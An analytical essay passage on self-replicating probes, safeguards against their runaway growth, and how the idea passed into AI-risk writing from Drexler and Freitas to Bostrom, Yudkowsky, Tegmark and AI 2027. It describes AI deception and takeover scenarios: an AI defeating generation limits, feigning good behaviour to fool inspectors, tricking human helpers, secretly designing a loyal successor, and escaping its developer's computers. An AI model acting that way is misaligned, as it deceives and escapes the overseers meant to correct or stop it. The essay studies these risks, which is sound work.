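Kowald illustrates the decline with what he calls a toy model. After *n* generations, a probe's working condition has fallen to *q*ⁿ of the original, and the time it needs to build a copy is

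T(n) = k / (qⁿ − S),

where *S* is the condition at which replication stops altogether. He assumes that each generation loses 5 per cent of its function, that replication stops at 10 per cent, and that the first copy takes 500 years, which makes *k* equal to 425. By the twentieth generation a copy takes about 1,600 years, and by the fortieth about 15,000. With stars five light-years apart and probes flying at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The probes never get beyond 225 light-years.

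The 5 per cent loss is only an illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on it. With the rest of Kowald's assumptions unchanged, smaller losses give these limits:

| Function lost per generation | Generations until replication stops | Distance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light-years |
| 1% | 230 | 1,150 light-years |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 | about 11,500 light-years |
| 0.01% | about 23,000 | about 115,000 light-years |

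In the last case the probes could cross the entire Galaxy before they failed.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a more accurate probe, or even one that avoids error catastrophe completely, as cells do. But he argues that nobody would want to, because greater accuracy means more inspections, more rejected parts and heavier equipment, all of which slow replication. Makers who live a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars to reports that arrive long after their deaths.

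This may be true of most civilisations, but a single civilisation that is patient, or whose members do not age, could fill the Galaxy. The model also assumes that all the probes in a generation are equally worn. If some copies were better than others, they would replicate faster and leave more descendants, offsetting some of the decline.

The error-correcting codes in Ellery's 2025 paper would not help with Kowald's errors, which are in the hardware, but the careful calibration Ellery also proposes might. A probe could check its tools against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star, instead of relying on gauges made by its worn-out parent probe.

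Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, disputes the general claim that lines of probes must fail after some number of generations. He considers growth rates, propulsion, the size of the starting economy and the motives of both makers and machines, and concludes that probes could spread freely across the Galaxy if starting conditions were favourable. Ellery cites him for the rule that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail, which is equivalent to *mv* being greater than one. Ashworth thinks the absence of probes here still allows for one or a very few industrial civilisations in the Galaxy, so he does not infer that we are alone.

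Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, is more doubtful. He expects probes to face a series of threats to their survival, and suggests that the number of survivors falls as a power of the number of threats. But that decline is too slow to stop a population that keeps doubling. If the share of lines of probes that survives *n* threats is 1/*n*², one line in 400 survives twenty threats. If the number of lines would otherwise have doubled twenty times by then, from one to about a million, about 2,600 would remain.

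### Probes that eat other probes

In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some mutant probes might prey on other probes. A finished probe is full of refined metal and working parts, so taking one apart could be easier than mining an asteroid. If the predators ate most of the other probes and then starved, few of either kind would remain for astronomers to find.

Wiley replies that the predators would first have to catch the original probes, which head outward at top speed. A predator that inherits their engines can go no faster, and it also has to stop to replicate. It could gain on them by stopping less often, but only in the direction it was travelling. Predators that arose east of the home star could never catch the probes heading west before those probes reached the edge of the Galaxy. The predators might still keep the region beyond them unexplored, and if enough arose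 on every side, they could confine the original probes.

Nicholson and Forgan find this persuasive, although they note Wiley's concession that explorers lingering in regions already explored would be easy prey. Their own simulation does not test the argument, because every copy in it is exact. It shows that replicating probes can explore up to a thousand times faster than a single probe.

The chase protects probes at the frontier but not their makers, who stay in the middle of the explored region. Predators that treated the makers' equipment as food could easily reach it.

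Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for populations such as foxes and rabbits. For a single star with *R* prey and *P* predators, they are

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = eRP − fP.

Here *b* is the rate at which prey reproduce, *K* the number of prey the star can support, *d* the rate at which predators destroy them, *e* the rate at which predators turn prey into more predators, and *f* the rate at which predators die. Without prey, the predators die out.

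With the values Forgan chose, a star can support 20,000 prey, and the populations settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. Predators keep the prey 95 per cent below the number the star could support, but a thousand probes at every star would still leave the Fermi paradox unsolved. Forgan then linked 500 stars and let probes travel between them. When he varied the growth rate, the capacity or the amount of travel between stars, the populations often kept rising and falling, but large numbers of prey survived every time.

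Forgan's simulations begin with predators already present at the first star, so they do not estimate how likely such a mutation is. He also assumes that stars never run out of raw materials, because he thinks a typical system contains so much debris that exhaustion would take too long to matter.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that a mutant probe would not be like a fox, which starves without rabbits. It would probably keep its ancestors' ability to mine, and would eat other probes as well. With *x* for the original probes and *y* for the predators, their equations are

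dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx.

The new term *Ay* is predator growth from raw materials, and *Bx* is the rate at which mutation turns originals into predators. If *A* is greater than the death rate γ, predators multiply whether or not they catch anything. The originals can increase only while there are fewer than (α − B)/β predators. Once the predators pass that number, as they eventually must, the originals decline to extinction and the predators keep growing exponentially.

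Both papers conclude that predators do not explain why we see no probes, but they differ on which probes would survive. In Forgan's paper, the original design survives alongside the mutants. Chen and colleagues expect mutants to replace it, and later mutants to replace those. That would be much worse for the makers, because none of the machines filling the galaxy would follow the original instructions.

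The second model is more realistic about what predators eat but less realistic about space. It treats all the probes as one population in which any predator can meet any prey, so Wiley's point about distance counts against it. Mutation weakens that point, since new predators could arise among the originals anywhere, including at the frontier. But Chen and colleagues say the originals die out even if the mutation happens only once, which is hard to believe if the originals are already moving away in every direction at the predators' top speed.

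### Stopping the errors, or the copies

Redundant memory of the kind Freitas gave REPRO works well against random damage. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damage at a given point, the chance that two or more are damaged there is about three in a trillion. But comparing the copies only shows whether they match, and all three can give the same wrong reading if the device that reads them is faulty or the description was already wrong when the probe duplicated it.

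*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes storing a machine's description of itself in magnetic core memory, which the Apollo spacecraft's computers used, because radiation rarely disturbs it. But core memory is bulky. The densest version Ellery describes holds 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so a gigabyte would fill 3,200 cubic metres, and each spare copy would need the same volume.

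Another approach is to make damaged copies fail. Freitas and Merkle report that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, recommends encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. The offspring would then be useless instead of slightly different. Encryption would not catch an error made after decryption, while the machine was carrying out the instructions.

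Chen and colleagues consider a "kill" code that shuts down any probe that has changed too much to recognise the originals as its own kind, and they advise against it. If a probe's ability to gather resources depends on that recognition, a single mutation could damage both abilities and might produce predators that eat only the original probes. The population would then rise and fall in cycles, or settle down, instead of growing exponentially. They count this as a failure because they want the probes to spread, but makers who feared runaway growth might prefer it.

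Ellery mainly proposes limiting the number of generations, using a mechanism modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. The probe's memory would have a tail of blank cells, and the probe would physically remove one before copying the rest. When the tail was gone, replication would stop. A number stored in software could flip back to its old value, but a removed cell could not reappear that way. If every machine makes two copies per generation and keeps working, thirteen generations give about 1.6 million machines.

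The weak point is the second copy, because both offspring of a generation must start with tails of the same length. The machine therefore needs another counter to make sure it builds only two. If that counter sticks, the machine can keep producing offspring without shortening the tail. Ellery compares this to cancer. Most human tumours make an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, and many of the others lengthen them in a different way, so at least two ways around the original counter have evolved.

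A generation limit also favours any machine whose counter is broken. Once the others have stopped copying themselves, its descendants are the only ones still multiplying, with no competition for materials. If each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the counter, there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one counter will have broken by the time 1.6 million machines have been made.

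Ellery's last defence is a computer virus stored in every machine, which would activate if the machine began a third copy. He considered having the virus set all the connections in the machine's neural networks to zero, but tiny metal whiskers can grow across gaps in circuits and might restore some of those connections. Instead, the virus would reconfigure the networks to output only their own settings. The trigger could also fail, and the machines with faulty triggers would be the ones that kept reproducing.

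For interstellar probes, the limit is also hard to set. Ellery suggests that 24 generations would be enough for the Galaxy because they would produce hundreds of billions of machines. But 24 hops of five light-years would take probes only 120 light-years from their starting point, and that region contains tens of thousands of stars. To reach the far side of the Galaxy in so few generations, each probe would have to pass thousands of nearer stars without stopping.

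Makers could also withhold something the machines need. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, describe a lunar replicator that needs sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so people on Earth could stop it by cutting off its salt. A depot at the lunar south pole would similarly control the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium. Such depots become bottlenecks as the machines multiply, which gives the operators a reason to add more depots or let the machines keep reserves, but either change would make a cutoff take longer to work. Controlling the salt supply would not work on Mars, and Ellery accepts that no cutoff of this kind would suit an interstellar probe, which has to use whatever materials it finds.

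Withholding instructions has the same drawback. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, a replicator does not carry its own description and builds only by following instructions sent from a central transmitter. It stops replicating if the transmissions stop. A probe 100 light-years away would need someone at home to keep transmitting for centuries, and anyone who took over the transmitter could send it harmful instructions.

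Freitas and Merkle favour withholding both parts and instructions, and they want national and international law to prohibit any replicator that is not "inherently safe". An inherently safe replicator, in their sense, cannot survive mutation or evolve, and does not compete with living things for resources. They admit that criminals or rogue states might ignore the ban, but expect defences like those we have against harmful organisms to work at least as well against machines.

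A self-replicating probe might just meet their definition if any copying error destroyed it and it mined only lifeless asteroids. But it would break a Foresight Institute rule they helped write, that replicators must not be able to reproduce in a natural, uncontrolled environment, such as an asteroid around another star. Strictly applied, the rule would prevent runaway probes by ruling out self-replicating probes altogether. Everyone capable of building one would also have to obey it, which is the same problem Sagan and Newman had.

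Ellery doubts that runaway replication is very realistic. He told Universe Today that machines could spread like a virus, "but only so far as there are resources available". That limit may be reassuring on the Moon, but a probe that can reach other stars has a great many resources available.

### A machine that copies itself perfectly

In all of these models, the trouble starts with a fault. A misaligned AI in charge of a probe could cause trouble without one, because its goals could be wrong from the beginning. Redundant memory, encryption and careful calibration would only help it pass those goals on intact.

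The collapse from copying errors that Kowald describes would not necessarily stop an AI either, since one that expected to last for millions of years could choose accuracy over speed. The predator-prey equations can let birth and death rates differ from star to star, but they do not allow for a machine that recognises it is losing and changes its behaviour to alter those rates.

The NASA team's doubts about built-in rules apply to the newer safeguards too. An AI that could rebuild its own memory could add cells to a shortened tail, and one that needed salt could hoard it or persuade someone to send more. Ellery and Eiben come closest to addressing this with their proposal to fix the settings of a machine's neural networks so that it cannot learn. They admit that even their lunar machines would need some adjustment, because no two circuits are exactly alike, and a probe at an unfamiliar star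 would have far more to learn.

An AI could satisfy Freitas and Merkle's definition of an inherently safe replicator by copying itself without error and mining only lifeless rock. It could still have, from the day it was launched, the "independent agenda" that they worry a machine might develop by evolving.

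## How did the idea pass from space engineering into AI-risk writing?

The idea of a runaway probe reached writers on AI risk between 1986 and 2017, partly through nanotechnology and partly through arguments about who would settle the galaxy. Many of the same people took part in both discussions. Engineers who worried about self-replicating machines mostly worried about faults in the copying or in the limits on growth, while writers on AI worry more about a machine that works well and pursues the wrong goal.

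### From asteroids to assemblers

Before he became known for nanotechnology, K. Eric Drexler worked on space manufacturing. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, he collaborated with Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who wanted people to live in large orbiting settlements. Drexler later sat on the board of the L5 Society, which campaigned for such settlements.

Drexler (1984), in *Space and Advanced Technology*, told the society's members that the timing of large-scale settlement might depend less on spacecraft than on AI and biochemistry. He expected AI systems to take over more and more engineering work. His most promising example was EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb and, with its users' help, had designed the winning fleet in two national war-game tournaments. He expected such systems to speed up the design of everything, including what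 he called assemblers, molecular machines that hold reactive molecules in position and bond them together to build structures to an exact atomic plan.

An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler compared assemblers to crabgrass seeds, which turn dirt and sunlight into more crabgrass. In space, replicating assemblers would use solar power and asteroids to build settlements without human labour. This was much the same as NASA's plan for a lunar factory, but with machinery the size of molecules.

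He also warned that "without great care we may not survive the arrival of assembler technology". He did not explain how it might kill us, but he thought competition between companies and countries made its arrival almost certain. His article brought together AI, self-replication, the resources of space and the possible end of humanity, two years before his famous book. But he expected AI to help engineers, and the danger to come from the assemblers.

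In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagines one replicator in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours there are more than 68 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if the chemicals didn't run out long before then. He uses the example to show both how fast replicators multiply and why they have to stop.

Gray goo comes later in the book and takes up only two paragraphs and a note. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. One laboratory accident might be enough to start the destruction. The machines need not be gray or gooey, but he chose the name to emphasize that replicators able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. They could win the competition for resources without being worth anything, and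 writers on AI later made the same point about intelligence.

Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's designs for molecular manufacturing in the early 1990s also followed the NASA team in offering two approaches, one of them a machine that copies itself as a unit.

### Joy's warning

Gray goo reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were all dangerous because they could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many". He had spent much of his career on computer networks. A message that copies itself can at worst bring down a network, but a physical replicator could do far more damage.

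He also thought these technologies would be easier to misuse than nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes rare materials and large facilities, whereas a small group might need only knowledge to build a replicator. He wanted people to give up some lines of research altogether.

Joy expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and called it "only a small step" from there to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. Freitas's difficulties with REPRO's mining and electronics suggest that the step could be large. Intelligence would help with the design, but Joy did not discuss how long it would take to build the necessary industry.

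Joy briefly mentioned self-replicating probes in the essay as a way for people to escape. He reported that some serious people wanted to colonise the galaxy with von Neumann probes before the new technologies destroyed us. He objected that most of humanity would be left behind, and that the survivors' problems might go with them or follow them later. He did not say what might follow, but if it were intelligent robots, they could use the same kind of probe.

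Some people who had taken gray goo seriously were no longer worried. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply to the essay, describes how one of them was depressed for months after reading *Engines of Creation*. Others interested in nanotechnology had since found gray goo harder to design than they had first imagined.

### How fast could replicators eat the biosphere?

Robert Freitas took up the question the same month. He had designed REPRO and co-edited the NASA study. Centauri Dreams also credits him with the first scientific search for alien probes, in the early 1980s, when he visually observed Lagrange points, where a small object can keep its position relative to two larger ones. By 2000 he was working for a nanotechnology company.

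Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, treated gray goo as an engineering problem. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. He took the growth equation from the NASA study:

M(t) = M₀e^(t/τ),

where *M₀* is the mass of the first replicator and *τ* is its replication time. The smallest machine he thought could do the job would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. The living world weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and is 23 per cent carbon, which is enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. To grow from one machine to that mass takes about 76 replication times, or roughly two hours.

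Replicators would also have to reach their food and get rid of their heat. Freitas worked out how long each of these would take:

| Limit | Conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | replication time of 100 seconds | about 2 hours |
| Spreading on the wind | one release site | about 30 days |
| Spreading on the wind | a million evenly spaced sites | about 40 minutes |
| Waste heat | warming of about 4°C | about 20 months |

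He therefore thought that limits on how the machines spread would not protect us from someone who released them in enough places. Heat was a stricter limit. With foreseeable methods, making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules, and if the machines worked too fast, they would burn or boil the material they were consuming.

Closure also matters here because the designs Freitas examined needed much more sulphur than living things or ordinary rock contain. Waiting for enough sulphur could make replication up to 41 times slower. He thought a more careful design could avoid shortages of several other elements.

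He concluded that there would be time to respond, because fast replicators would be detectable by their heat and slow ones would take months or years. But the heat would not slow them until there were a great many. In one of his examples, the replicators hold the Earth's average temperature to 27°C. They do not have to slow down until their total mass reaches 50 million tons, which the growth equation allows in less than two hours if they are already widely spread. The remaining seventeen doublings take about seven months, which is a long time to respond if defenders have their own machines ready, but not if they still have to invent them.

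Freitas knew this and recommended starting on defences early. He also called for an immediate international moratorium on building foraging replicators, and for satellites to watch for unexplained heat. He thought an accident highly unlikely, because designing a machine that can digest every kind of living thing would take a long and deliberate effort.

### An opponent that hides

The paper soon drew criticism on an email list for Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed the hard numbers, but his main objection was that the defenders' machines were far more advanced than the attackers'. In one of Freitas's examples, about 10²¹ microscopic robots inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Finney expected gray goo to be possible long before anyone could build such a system.

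Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that year, agreed. He already had ties to the nanotechnologists. Freitas had thanked him for comments on a draft, and he was a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Yudkowsky (2000) added that the battle plans were not "twisted enough" for a real arms race. If the defenders' robots could detect the replicators, the replicators might also detect the robots and hide. He compared Freitas's analysis to concluding that the Internet is secure after studying a computer's transistors and finding that the computer almost never accepts a wrong password.

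A safety calculation therefore has to account for how an intelligent opponent would respond to it. Freitas could work out how fast a replicator grows and how much heat it gives off because neither depends on what the defenders are doing. An opponent can look at the same calculation and choose a slower or cooler machine, or attack the satellites first. In 2000 Yudkowsky was thinking of human designers and didn't mention AI, but the objection would apply equally to an AI.

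Drexler, meanwhile, was moving away from gray goo, which he called an "obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). He and Chris Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A desktop factory with molecular parts would be simpler and more efficient, and, like a printer, it couldn't move around by itself. Nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of making a runaway replicator. Drexler wrote that if he could start again, he would choose a less catchy name and describe the desktop factory sooner.

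His argument was about incentives, and he did not claim that runaway replication was physically impossible. The argument is good when applied to manufacturers but weaker for an army that wants a weapon, and Drexler himself thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology. It is weaker still for a misaligned AI that wants to stop depending on human factories. Such an AI would have a strong reason to build machines that can work and multiply in the open, and might not find the engineering so difficult.

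### Settlers nobody can catch

People interested in space settlement reached some of the same conclusions without nanotechnology. They started from a premise Frank Tipler had stated in 1980. *More Recent Developments*, by Taylor and Dorin, quotes him as saying that once a self-replicating machine reaches another solar system, that system's "entire resources" become available to whoever controls the machine. He added that the machine could not become obsolete, because its makers could radio it instructions for building the latest devices. This raised the question of who would control the machine.

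The roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent robots to succeed humanity, and did not mind. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described them as our descendants. Bill Joy quotes a harsher passage from Moravec's *Robot* (1999), which compares people to the South American marsupials that died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Robot companies would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought that taxes and laws requiring the companies to be "nice" might delay this for a long time.

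Such laws work only where somebody can enforce them. In *Robot*, Moravec then describes machines, and people who have turned themselves into machines, leaving for space, where Earth's restrictions no longer apply. They compete, grow and spread outward, and eventually turn most of the matter they reach into something that thinks. Here, going into space does take them out of human control. But they don't need a separate probe, because they make the journey themselves, and nobody on Earth is trying to recall them.

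Robin Hanson, the economist who named the Great Filter, described a similar process in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He wanted to predict how interstellar colonists would behave without knowing what they were or what they wanted. He argued that competition would determine their behavior, at least at the frontier. Colonists arrive at a star, use its resources to build "seeds", and launch them toward other stars. Whatever the colonists prefer on average, the ones at the frontier will descend from those who moved fastest.

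To see how strong the effect is, suppose two groups leave the same star and travel at a tenth of the speed of light between stars five light-years apart. One group stays 1,000 years at each stop and the other only 100. After 10,500 years the patient group has gone 50 light-years and the hasty group 350, which gives the hasty group access to a volume of space about 340 times as large.

If burning more of a star's resources makes the next seeds faster, the colonists who win the race will be those who burn more. This is the waste that Hanson's title refers to. It can happen without copying errors or malicious colonists. More careful colonists could not easily prevent it, because the settlers everyone else would most like to stop are the ones who gave up everything else for speed, and they would be hard to catch. Wiley later used the same geometry to argue that predators could not catch the original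 probes.

### Putting a number on the stakes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the two discussions together. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defined the term and listed the forms such a catastrophe might take. He included gray goo, citing Drexler and Freitas, but thought responsible engineering could prevent such an accident and worried more about people using nanotechnology as a weapon. He also cited Hanson's colonisation race, in which selection favours replicators that use all their resources to send out more probes. Bostrom counted this as a way to lose our potential even if nobody dies, because the winners might retain nothing that we value.

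Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence as a separate risk. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom does not say how the machine would do this, but it would need some form of self-replicating industry to finish in any reasonable time. The fault would lie in the superintelligence's programming, because the industry would do exactly what the superintelligence directed it to do.

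In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom used space settlement to measure the loss from an existential catastrophe. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about thirty trillion potential lives. The figure would be far higher if computers ran simulated minds.

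Bostrom concluded that someone who wants the largest possible number of good lives should care far more about safety than about speed, even though this looks like an argument for going as quickly as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the period available for settlement is a billion years, a delay of ten million years uses up only 1 per cent of it. Reducing the chance of losing everything by one percentage point would make up for that delay.

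Many people reject the moral premise that failing to create a possible person is a loss comparable to a death. Bostrom's figures also require that settling all those stars be possible and affordable, and self-replicating probes are the usual reason for thinking it is. Without them, a catastrophe on Earth would still be terrible, but the loss would be limited to billions of lives and whatever future we could have in the solar system. Probes had become part of the case for how much AI safety matters, even in arguments that did not involve a runaway probe.

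### Paperclips and hired hands

Bostrom published his best-known example in another 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Unlike the factories in Dick's *Autofac*, the AI would know that people had enough paperclips but would keep making them.

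Bostrom's paperclip example is close to Drexler's remark about crabgrass. In both, something spreads because it is good at spreading, and nothing we value is left. But gray goo would be worthless because it has no mind, whereas the paperclip maker has a very capable one. Bostrom wanted to show that intelligence does not by itself produce goals that people would approve of. He could have made that point with a machine that stayed on Earth, but the spread into space shows that the goal has no natural stopping point, since there is always more matter to use.

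Yudkowsky gave a much more detailed account of how an AI might get started. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. His AI begins with an Internet connection and no robots. It works out which proteins would fold into useful shapes, then emails orders for the corresponding DNA to commercial laboratories. It pays somebody to mix the contents of the packages, or tricks them into doing it. The proteins assemble into a crude molecular machine, which builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology.

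In 1981, Drexler had proposed a similar path from proteins to assemblers, but with human researchers doing the work over many years. Yudkowsky's AI might do it in weeks, because it thinks much faster than people and needs little help from them. He offered this as one possible route, and thought a superintelligence might well find a quicker one. His scenario takes place on Earth, without a starship.

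By this point the replicator has become a tool for an AI. In Drexler's accident, the danger comes entirely from the replicators, and engineers can prevent it by building machines that cannot survive outside a factory. In Yudkowsky's scenario, safe factories built by people make little difference, because the AI designs its own. It needs replicators only because it has no body to act with, and if people made replicators impossible, it would look for another way to act, such as using robots or human employees.

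Until its machines can supply everything they need, the AI in this scenario depends on laboratories, couriers and at least one helper, any of whom might notice something odd. The first proteins also have to work well enough to build the next machine, and an AI might need many experiments to achieve this, however fast it thinks. Yudkowsky's critics can therefore accept that a superintelligence would be dangerous and still expect it to need months or years to become independent. That would give people more time to discover what it was doing and switch it off.

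### Eternity in six hours

Bostrom had estimated what was at stake in one supercluster. Two of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), worked out how much of the universe a civilisation could reach. Their paper, *Eternity in six hours*, was mainly about the Fermi paradox. They argued that travel between galaxies is easy enough for civilisations in millions of other galaxies to have reached us by now, which makes their absence harder to explain. Drexler later joined the same institute, where, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, he worked mainly on AI risk. He has also written on the Fermi paradox and space colonisation.

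Their method was one that Drexler had called exploratory engineering, which means designing with devices that known physics allows, whether or not anyone can build them yet. The plan runs as follows:

1. Robots mine Mercury and turn it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The first collectors power more mining, which produces more collectors. If it takes five years to turn mined material into working collectors, the robots take Mercury apart in about 31 years, and do most of the work in the last four.
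2. Factories build replicators weighing about 30 grams each, with a rocket for slowing down at the far end.
3. Electromagnetic launchers fire the probes directly at other galaxies, so that they need no fuel for the start of the journey. Some will hit dust on the way, so each galaxy gets several.
4. A probe that arrives safely builds copies of itself and settles the rest of that galaxy.

The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, and the most distant are already out of reach. The number a probe can get to depends on its speed:

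| Launch speed | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | about 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | about 760 million |
| 99% of light speed | about 4.1 billion |

The title refers to the energy the Sun gives off in six hours, about 8 × 10³⁰ joules. Suppose the builders send 40 probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light to each of 4.1 billion galaxies. Each probe's share is about 5 × 10¹⁹ joules, enough to bring roughly 90 kilograms to that speed if the launchers waste nothing. The replicator weighs only 30 grams, which leaves plenty of energy for its rocket and for losses in the launchers.

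The result depends heavily on those 30 grams. REPRO's seed weighed 443 tons, about fifteen million times as much. If everything else in the plan had to grow in proportion, it would need about ten thousand years of the Sun's output instead of six hours. That is still short by astronomical standards, so Armstrong and Sandberg's conclusion about the Fermi paradox could still hold. But a civilisation would have to stay committed to the project for longer than any human institution has lasted.

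The other major uncertainty, as in Kipping's model, is whether a probe could still work after travelling between galaxies. The plan reduces one danger that earlier designs faced, the build-up of copying errors. Every probe sent between galaxies comes straight from the Solar System, so errors can't build up from one galaxy to the next, though they could still build up while the probes were settling a galaxy.

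The plan needs highly capable automation, since nobody could supervise the work on Mercury by hand or travel in a 30-gram craft. It does not need a misaligned AI, and the paper presented it as something humanity could do. The same numbers apply to any intelligence that gained control of the Sun's energy, which is why writers on AI found them useful.

### What a superintelligence would do with probes

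In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the calculation to estimate what he called humanity's cosmic endowment. He calculated that probes could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99 per cent of it. He estimated that computers powered by those stars could simulate at least 10⁵⁸ human lives. The book's bibliography lists both Freitas's paper on REPRO and his calculation about gray goo, so in this case there is a direct link between spacecraft design and AI-risk writing.

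Bostrom also uses probes to explain why a superintelligence would seek so many resources. He argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and that an AI able to build self-replicating probes could get them while using very few of its own. Tipler had argued that an alien civilisation would need to pay only for the first probe, and Bostrom applies the same point to a machine that people might build.

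In Bostrom's main takeover scenario, however, the AI uses probes to settle the universe only after its attack, when nobody is left for it to escape from. It behaves well while it is weak, prepares in secret, and strikes once people can no longer stop it, perhaps with tiny robots or nerve gas from hidden molecular factories. A reader who thought interstellar travel was impossible would still have to answer Bostrom's argument about the takeover.

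Secret preparation also differs from a copying error that is too rare for inspectors to find. If Bostrom's AI is misaligned, its makers could inspect it every day and still wrongly conclude that it is safe, because it can adjust its behavior to match what they hope to see.

The physicist Max Tegmark proposed a more hopeful use for probes in *Life 3.0* (2017). In the scenario, as Taylor and Dorin describe it, people stay at home while probes travel to another planet and prepare it. The probes then set up a superintelligent AI there, perhaps using information sent from Earth, and the AI builds human embryos or even adults from local atoms. Taylor and Dorin think this "pushes credibility to the very limits". The scenario also makes the settlers completely dependent on an AI that nobody on Earth can supervise.

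Tegmark recognised that even a superintelligence might have trouble controlling outposts many light-years away. He suggested that it could station simple, loyal guard AIs beside them to destroy any outpost that stopped cooperating. The guards would be safer than the AIs they watched because they would be too limited to develop plans of their own. But each guard would have to stay loyal for a very long time and recognise when something much cleverer than itself was disobeying.

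His accounts of an AI breaking out of human control are set on Earth, where it tricks its operators or finds a flaw in the computers that confine it. In these scenarios, copying software matters first, and it takes minutes and needs no mine or refinery. An AI that gets onto other people's computers has closure from the start, as long as people keep those computers running.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for developing AI that thousands of researchers and others have signed. One principle calls for strict safety and control measures on any AI designed to improve or copy itself in ways that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity. The NASA team had worried about the same two abilities in 1980, when they asked whether anyone could switch off a machine that rewrites its own programs and rebuilds its own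 parts.

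## How do current arguments about irreversible AI escape use the probe?

Few writers on AI risk in 2025 and 2026 described an AI escaping by leaving Earth. Those who discussed self-replicating probes mostly described them as Bostrom had, as something an AI launches after it has defeated humanity.

In the ninth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a superintelligence that pushes its technology close to the limits of physics. They explain the details on the book's website, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* The AI uses artificial ribosomes, draws energy from the stars and boils the oceans to cool its machines. On boiling the oceans, they refer readers to Robert Freitas's 2000 paper on gray goo. They write that the AI might meet aliens after spreading through the universe for hundreds of millions of years,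 and cite a 2021 paper by Robin Hanson on the Fermi paradox. Their list of technologies does not include a probe, although something would have to carry the AI between stars. They write that it doesn't matter how close to the physical limits a superintelligence could get, because they wanted to give readers a sense of what is at stake. Nick Bostrom had used space settlement for the same purpose in 2003.

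The probe appears by name in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It follows a race between a fictional American company and its Chinese rival. In the ending where the race continues, the company's AI, Agent-4, secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of people. The successor wins the government's trust, and people help it build factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. It is then replaced by a joint American and Chinese AI, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and only then launches "Von Neumann probes to colonize space". By 2035 its robots have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into satellites around the Sun, much as Armstrong and Sandberg proposed to do with Mercury.

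### Escaping from a computer

*AI 2027* uses the word "escape" in a more ordinary sense. In its scenario, intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI might get off its developer's computers and ally itself with a foreign power. Agent-4, an AI in the scenario, never tries to escape because it has more to gain by staying. As long as it appears loyal, the company gives it more responsibility and lets it design the next system.

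In AI companies' safety policies and incident reports, too, "escape" and "self-replication" usually mean that an AI has got out of its test environment or copied its software to another computer. Finding every copy could be very hard, but each one runs on a machine that somebody on Earth can reach and switch off.

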